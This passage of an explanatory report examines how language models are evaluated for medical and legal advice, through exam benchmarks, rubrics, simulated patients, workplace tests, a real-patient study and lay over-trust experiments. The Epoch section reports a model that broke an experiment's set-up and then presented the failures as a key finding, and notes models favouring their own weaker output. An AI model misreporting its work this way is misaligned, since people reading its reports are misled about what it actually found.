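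These rates describe the models of that time. Later studies of related gaps suggest that the problem has shrunk in stronger models but depends heavily on the task. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took calculations that models could do and changed them so that the usual method no longer applied. The failure rate on the changed calculations ranged from 3% to 36% across nine model configurations, and weaker models did worse. But in the clearest case of a method used outside its valid range, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted.

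*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a much larger gap on a test of reasoning about other people. A Llama model identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply this knowledge. On another test, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points. Part of the lost performance was recoverable, which suggests models sometimes have the knowledge but fail to use it.

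Models can also be unreliable at judging definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models deliberately falsified definitions, some of which left out an essential phrase. Every model accepted 69 of them. In some cases, a model's written reasoning identified the problem, but the model approved the definition anyway. A lawyer who made the same mistake with a contract could miss a changed clause.

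### What people infer from one good answer

Most of an exam result's effect comes from what people conclude from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such conclusions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Their *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f), is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

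To measure how seeing one answer changes what people expect of a model, researchers asked people how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. This produced 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their minds. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants judged quite well whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but were much worse at this for models.

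These judgements matter because people decide which questions to give a model. Let h(x | f) be the share of model f's use that goes to question x, and let t be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A more capable model can do worse on this measure. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who see the second model solve a multivariable problem will trust it with single-variable calculus too. If they use it equally for all three kinds of problem, it is right two-thirds of the time, while the first model, which they trust only with arithmetic, is always right.

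The researchers then compared eight real models with the expectations people would form of them. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who wanted 99% confidence, it came last with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much smaller model, at 0.392. The differences at that threshold are small, and the expectations came from a statistical model trained on the survey. The result is stronger evidence that more capable models aren't always more predictable than it is that GPT-4 was a worse choice for serious questions. People may also have become better judges of models since 2024.

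A licence is useful to a patient because people can reasonably infer some of a doctor's abilities from others. A doctor who can manage a rare metabolic disorder can also read a thermometer. A model that passes a hard exam may still fail at simple tasks, but the pass encourages people to assume that it can do them.

### Questions the model has already seen

An exam is a much weaker test if the candidate has already seen the questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources. This reuse makes it more likely that a model's training data included the questions, and perhaps the answers. People also practise on past papers, but they cannot absorb nearly as much text as a model is trained on.

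If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of an exam and can solve 60% of the remaining questions, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72, or 72%. But a client with a new problem of the same difficulty should expect the model to be right only 60% of the time. A reader can't tell from the score alone how much of it came from memory.

Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new questions or keeping them secret. For some of their tests, Mancoridis and colleagues used poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. But new questions become less useful as models are trained on later data. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, ties each question to a particular date. A model trained on data from after that date may answer from memory, so the question may no longer test whether it can find and analyse the evidence.

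A model can also rely on a memorised pattern when the exact question is new, as in a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that are easy for people. Errors of this kind and accepted false premises together made up 8% of the wrong answers.

### One try against many

Candidates usually take a licensing exam once, and examiners assume that someone who knows the correct dose today will know it tomorrow. This is less certain with a chatbot, which usually chooses each token partly at random and so can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

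*Humanity's First Exam* measures how often this happens. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that change such things as names, word order or the layout of a picture, while the logic stays the same. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, its accuracy on a single try is c/6, and the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

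C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. For a whole family, the researchers multiplied this figure across the four questions, which amounts to demanding 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. On the stricter 16-answer measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models on one try also widened on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points on the 16-answer measure, although refusals to answer accounted for a few points of the larger gap.

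If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than this because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it tended to repeat its few mistakes. Asking such a model the same question again would rarely expose an error, but rewording the question might, since in most of the question families that a leading model failed, it got only one question wrong.

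The absolute figures are weak evidence about professional advice. The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On families of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models. The study does not show that models are less consistent than professionals, because nobody tested whether people would answer correctly every time.

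The relevant measure depends on who is relying on the model. For a patient who asks one question, it is single-try accuracy, the chance that the answer is correct. A clinic that wants to let a chatbot answer a type of question without supervision needs to know whether it will answer correctly for every patient, however they phrase the question.

### What exam scores still establish

A high score on new questions is good evidence of broad knowledge. Sivanathan and colleagues, who oppose letting models triage patients on their own, accept that models now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams and that their weakness is elsewhere. Someone who wants to know what a textbook says about a common condition has good reason to use a model with such a score.

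An exam score may reveal less about a model's specific abilities than about its general capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings from two benchmarks for the same ability. The benchmarks may largely measure one general capability. If so, a good result on a test of "legal reasoning" adds little to what a good result on a test of legal knowledge has already shown.

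A failed exam is easier to interpret than a passed one. A passing model may still have misreadings that the examiner never thought of, so a pass is informative only if we assume something about how models go wrong. We need no such assumption to interpret a wrong answer to a keystone question, because it shows that f differs from f\*. A model that regularly fails questions on drug interactions should not advise on them. A regulator could reasonably use an exam to exclude models, but would need interactive tests or tests on real work before admitting one.

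Even a failure is evidence about a model only if the marking is right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers on leading physics benchmarks. All six benchmarks they audited had flaws such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes, and benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the cases they examined. The models were much better at physics than their published scores suggested. As models approach the level of the people who write the answer keys, examiners need to check a surprising failure before counting it against the model.

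## Tests that use professional work instead of exam questions

Researchers have also built tests in which the model must do more of a professional's work than an exam requires. The model may have to write an answer, question a simulated patient, or produce a finished report or spreadsheet. In a few tests, it interacts with real patients. Tests closer to practice can show more about competence, but their results also depend more on who grades the work and what the graders count as good.

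### Points for a written answer

Grading written answers consistently requires a *rubric*, a list of criteria describing what a good answer contains and what a bad one might contain. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 invented health conversations, and clinicians wrote the criteria for each one. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues call it the largest public benchmark for medical answers in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026).

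Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. Let p_i be the points for criterion i, and let m_i be 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

Σ p_i · m_i / (sum of all the positive p_i)

so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100%.

Suppose a clinician had written the following rubric for the man who asked ChatGPT about his double vision.

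| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to hospital now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Names a stroke as a possible cause | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about weakness or trouble speaking | +5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | No | Yes |
| Says such symptoms usually pass on their own | −8 | No | No |
| **Score** | | 17/25 = 68% | 15/25 = 60% |

The two scores are close, but only answer A sends the patient to hospital. Answer B's points for less important things make up for the omission. Giving the first criterion more points would widen the gap, but when points are added together, those for other criteria can always offset some of the loss. A driving examiner avoids this by failing anyone who makes one dangerous mistake, even if they do everything else well.

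The number of points given to each criterion can also make little difference to how answers compare. DeLucia and colleagues scored answers on HealthBench's completeness criteria twice, once with the clinicians' points and once with every criterion counting equally. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993.

Legal benchmarks use similar rubrics. BigLaw Bench, from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, awards points for what a lawyer would expect to find in a piece of work and deducts them for errors. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, averaged 90.2%, but only 40% of its answers got full marks. Despite the high average, a lawyer would still have had to read all of the work before sending it to a client, because the average does not show which answers fell short.

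Rubrics can cover much more than whether the final answer is right. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on second opinions about difficult published cases. Its physician-developed rubric covers the use of the patient's facts, the ordering of problems, the reasoning, the plan for managing the illness, and safety. The researchers wanted this breadth because, in some settings, a second opinion from a human expert changes the treatment more often than the diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on every component.

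### When a model does the grading

Bokov and colleagues had 3,040 final reports to grade, far more than a few physicians could read carefully. They graded them with a language model after calibrating it against physicians' ratings on 110 other cases. Many benchmarks now rely on model graders, which may favour confident, well-organised text as human raters do. For seven of the eight systems, reports in a structured clinical format scored higher on average than free-form ones. The structure may have improved the content, but it may also have made the reports look more like a physician's.

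DeLucia and colleagues tested whether model graders notice what an answer leaves out. This is important for safety because a patient can sometimes catch a false statement by checking it elsewhere, but an omission gives no sign that anything is missing. The graders' AUC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At a setting that caught 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the grader would have saved them almost no work.

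Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's reason was that the answer did not mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

These results are weaker evidence against rubrics than they first appear. The three graders, Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini, are weaker than the best current models, and they mostly graded without a list of what a complete answer should contain. A grader with a clinician's checklist only has to decide whether each item is present. In HealthBench's original validation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 out of 1 on F1, a measure of how well its decisions on individual criteria matched clinicians'. DeLucia and colleagues also got much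 better results with the clinicians' checklists, but set those results aside because a model using the same checklists had produced the reference grades. With a checklist, the expert judgement goes into writing the criteria instead of grading the answers. If the clinician forgot to list a danger, a grader that follows the list will not penalise an answer for missing it.

### Simulated patients

Simulated cases require the model to decide what to ask, unlike rubric-graded tests, which give it a question to answer. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes how Microsoft turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The model or physician starts with a short account of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. Each test adds a virtual cost, so a system cannot do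 well on both accuracy and cost by ordering everything.

This exercise uses a published case report instead of a patient. In the version that Microsoft described in a 2025 preprint, a language model has the case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the report doesn't mention, the model makes up a plausible result. Another model compares the player's final diagnosis with the published one.

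Microsoft also built a system to take the test, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It makes a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them, and check the cost of each medical test before ordering it. Microsoft AI announced the latest results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO named the right diagnosis in 83% of the test's journal cases, against 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

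The comparison depends heavily on whether physicians can use references. In the 2025 round, 21 physicians from the US and UK worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI, and averaged 20%. For the 2026 results, the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives 22% for physicians without references and 36% for those who could use textbooks and search the web. If the two groups were otherwise alike, references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap with MAI-DxO, leaving it 47 points ahead.

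The choice of physicians also favoured the machine. Hospitals would normally give cases this hard to a specialist or a team, but IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not include specialists. King and Nori reply that no single physician could cover the full range of the journal's cases. That is a fair point about individuals, but a hospital does not need one person to cover everything. The result supports using such a system where the alternative is a generalist working alone, as it is for many patients. It does not show how the system compares with a well-staffed teaching hospital.

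Another objection is that the journal publishes unusual, instructive cases, so a system could do well on them by favouring rare diseases and then alarm ordinary patients. The 80% score on common presentations, drawn from the MIMIC-IV-ED collection of emergency department records, is good evidence against that. However, the physicians' 47% is low enough to raise a doubt about the simulation. Emergency doctors usually see the patient's colour, breathing and distress before they read anything, so a text simulation removes information they normally have, but none that a text-only model would have.

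Much of the improvement seems to come from the underlying models, with the panel adding to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to IT之家. The result may not fully apply to a patient typing into a chatbot, who may have access to a similar model but not to the procedure that makes it ask questions and weigh tests.

A correct diagnosis is also only part of the care a patient needs. The simulation did not establish how patients would fare, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Bokov and colleagues cite an earlier test on 2,400 real hospital cases that also examined whether models gathered information properly and followed treatment guidelines. Models that diagnosed accurately did not necessarily perform adequately in the rest of the process.

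### Finished work beside an expert's

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests models on the kinds of documents that professionals in 44 occupations produce, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which.

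The score is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work. Ties complicate the score because a model that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45 has a win rate of 40%, but it wins or ties in 55% of comparisons.

- Counting only wins gives 40%.
- Counting a tie as half a win gives 47.5%.
- Counting wins and ties together gives 55%.

The same results can put the model behind the professionals or ahead of them, depending on how ties are counted. OpenAI's headline figure combines wins and ties. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the test launched, scored 47.6%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025.

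Blind grading makes the results hard to dismiss as prejudice for or against machines, and the models are compared with real professional work. But a comparison only records which of two documents the graders preferred, and both could be unusable. It also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. A model that won 70 comparisons by a small margin and lost 30 because it invented a precedent or misread a dosage would have a good win rate but be dangerous to rely on. Experts agreed on which version was better only about 71% of the time, so small differences in win rate are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

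The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, because somebody has already decided what the client needs, collected the files and written the instructions. In practice, a lawyer may spend the first meeting working out that the client needs a different document from the one they asked for.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also criticise GDPval's choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that fields shouldn't be picked by their share of the economy when AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers and concentrates on fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026, although Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. Because the leading model can be poor in a particular field,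 a client with a legal problem would need to look at the legal score.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models its own staff's work to test whether the results were good enough to use, which is a different standard from being better than another document. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

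The rubric was based on what Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, insist that this is a fail, because every output would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so 65% does not mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

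One error shows what the missing third can contain. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the report would have taken this for a clear result, because recognizing the mistake in the set-up required knowing how the experiment worked.

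Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of exam-like benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution when a model checks its own work.

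The result of "none on any task" is partly explained by Epoch's choice of tasks. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that models can do, only tasks they fail will remain. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, at analysing a data centre.

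Epoch is a single organisation, and its staff are researchers rather than doctors or lawyers. Its approach still suits professional advice better than a win rate does, because the legal test is whether work reached an accepted standard, not whether it was better than a colleague's. It also shows who can benefit from imperfect work. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria may save a solicitor hours if the solicitor can identify what it misses, which a client usually cannot do.

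### Real patients

Every test so far used tasks written in advance, whereas real patients bring complaints that nobody has edited. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. It had already done well on 302 of the New England Journal's cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) tested it with 100 adults who had urgent-care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. A human supervisor watched every conversation and could stop it, and a doctor then saw the patient as usual.

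Researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three had included it in 75%. Evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without knowing who had written which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

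That advantage concerns the part of medicine that is hardest to learn from textbooks. A practical plan depends on what the clinic can arrange this week and what the patient will do. But the comparison does not measure judgement alone, because the doctors had met their patients and AMIE had only a chat to go on. Someone who consults a chatbot at home also gives it only a chat to go on, but has no doctor's appointment afterwards.

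The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations cannot show that dangerous ones are rare. If each conversation had a probability p of needing an intervention, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)^100

With p at 3%, this comes to about 4.8%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below about 3%, but it provides little evidence about whether the rate is one in fifty or one in five thousand. That difference matters for a service that millions of people use. A sample of 100 could also be too small to detect a moderate difference in quality between AMIE and the doctors, so "no significant difference" doesn't show that they were equally good.

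The study had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. It mainly showed that a supervised system could take histories from real patients without obvious problems. Microsoft has announced research with real patients in the same hospital's emergency department and wards.

### Checkable and open-ended work

AMIE did as well as the doctors on diagnosis, which can be checked against a later record, but worse on practicality, which takes judgement. Epoch's models were likewise better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how it performs on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers firmly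 rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

Post-training on tasks that a program can check may account for such a gap, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. The tests of AMIE, MAI-DxO and Epoch's models used different systems and standards, so together they suggest that a gap exists but cannot show how it has changed. Models have also improved enough at open-ended work that Epoch dropped one of its tasks. Professional advice combines checkable and open-ended questions in a single consultation. A scan may show whether an elderly man has a tumour, but no test can determine whether he should have an operation that could leave him dependent on others.

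Studies of real use could answer some of these questions, but medicine has few of them. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 of these were randomised trials. The total includes reviews and commentaries, which lowers the percentage, but 84 trials is few for a technology that so many patients already use. Trials like the one of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya are still rare. Among records on safety guardrails, only 0.71% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

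Published studies are also testing increasingly old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the same mix. The median randomised trial tested a 21-month-old model, and half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version precisely enough to identify the system tested.

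Bin Tareaf and colleagues think randomised trials lag behind current models more because of which models researchers choose than because careful trials take a long time. In 62% of the trials, the model tested came from a family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research, though this finding is tentative because only 22 trials fell into that group. The team suggests that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model while it runs. Replacing the model would keep the evidence current, but patients at the start and end of the trial would receive advice from different systems. A hospital relying on the combined result would have to assume that the later model was at least as safe as the earlier one, and a higher benchmark score would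 not be enough to show that.

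## What laypeople believe and do when a model advises them

Unlike a hospital, which can test a model before relying on it, a layperson usually has only the answer and must judge from its wording whether to believe it. Experiments on belief have found a good deal of *over-trust*, which means relying on an answer more than its reliability warrants. But in the largest experiment on what people do with a chatbot's advice, much of the information the models could provide did not inform people's decisions.

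### How sure the reader is and how sure the model is

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured two kinds of confidence in the same answer. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which researchers can read from the model's numerical output. Human confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be correct, judging from the text alone.

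The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own measured confidence. To calculate it, the researchers compared how far each strays from the model's actual accuracy. They sorted N answers into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, conf(B_m) is their average confidence and acc(B_m) is the share that are correct. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and another 40 a 50% chance. If 36 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

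A reader who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, when 60% of them are, has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell which ones to doubt. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the reader's does. AUC again measures this separation, here as the probability that a correct answer gets more confidence than an incorrect one.

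In the experiments, 301 participants in the US each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. One group of participants saw the models' usual explanations, while another saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
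|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

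When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they did only slightly better than chance at spotting the wrong answers, although the models' probabilities contained much of the information they needed. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at spotting them.

The calibration gap is less consistent. It was wide for the multiple-choice questions and almost absent for GPT-4o's trivia. Its size also depends on which questions the researchers chose, and they deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who roughly knew its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does much less to explain why readers could not tell which answers were wrong.

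Readers had more confidence in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though the extra words could not make the same answer more accurate. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (average AUC 0.54) than with the third kind (0.57). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes to the problem, because raters tend to prefer detailed explanations and so teach models to write them.

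Readers did respond sensibly to plain statements of doubt. The researchers simulated what would happen if a model opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" according to its own confidence, with cut-offs of 65% and 75% for GPT-3.5. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows. The simulation kept only those judgements where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But across all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers still averaged an AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.589 for the usual explanations.

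Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants choose better answers themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' choices, because people who learned to doubt an answer still did not know the correct one. A patient or client who doubted an answer could ask a professional, which the experiment did not allow.

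### Advice from a lawyer, a doctor or a model

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, studied belief in legal advice using 18 short problems in UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions people had posted online. GPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the relevant field each answered every problem. Across three experiments with 288 people, each participant saw nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers.

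In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who did not know who had written it gave the model's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who did know gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, not a significant difference. In the second experiment, 78 new participants, who were not told the source, again rated the model's answers higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. In the third, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

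The preference for the model is small, and the evidence that labels changed it is weak. The lawyers' training gave them no advantage with readers, which is more striking. Length cannot explain this, because the lawyers wrote more, averaging 170 words to the model's 124. The model's prose was harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge.

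Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the experiments do not show that people preferred worse advice. In one case, though, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to put up a plain timber one. The model treated the refusal as final and advised the owner to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its material and colour matter only in places such as conservation areas. Each participant saw only one of these answers, as a real client would, so those who saw the model's answer got no hint from it that the council might have been wrong.

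One medical study did grade the answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers high in accuracy and 44% low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 laypeople each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

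| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on the first three measures. The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors', and participants were about equally willing to follow all three kinds.

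This result calls for caution for two reasons. The doctors had typed quick replies to a website, some of them ungrammatical and hard to follow, and participants said they understood these replies less well than GPT-3's. "Low accuracy" is also a loose category, covering answers that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse, and those physicians knew that a machine had written them. Other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. The study is therefore better evidence that laypeople favor clear writing than that they would follow dangerous advice.

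In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference. The main exception was that people trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. Labels don't show readers whether a particular answer is right, and neither study gives much hope that they would correct over-trust, though telling people that they are reading AI output may be right for other reasons.

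### Where good advice gets lost

In all these experiments, someone else had already put the question to the model. A person with symptoms has to decide what to type, read the reply, perhaps type more, and then act. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues followed 1,298 people in the UK through that whole process.

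Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly given access to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or placed in a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered.

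| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the chain is roughly

0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

The models could identify a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They mentioned one in conversation with participants about 72% as often, and at most about half of the relevant conditions they mentioned appeared in the participants' final answers. The last figure overstates the chatbots' influence, since some participants probably named a condition they had thought of themselves.

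The first loss came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out facts that the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users, like the man with double vision, steered the model towards a narrow answer by asking a narrow question, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

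The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two users described the signs of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. This is another example of the discrimination gap, here affecting what people do. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

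The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did. Using a chatbot instead of a search made no significant difference to the decision that matters most to a patient, which is where to go and how soon. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with 56.3% for the models alone, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

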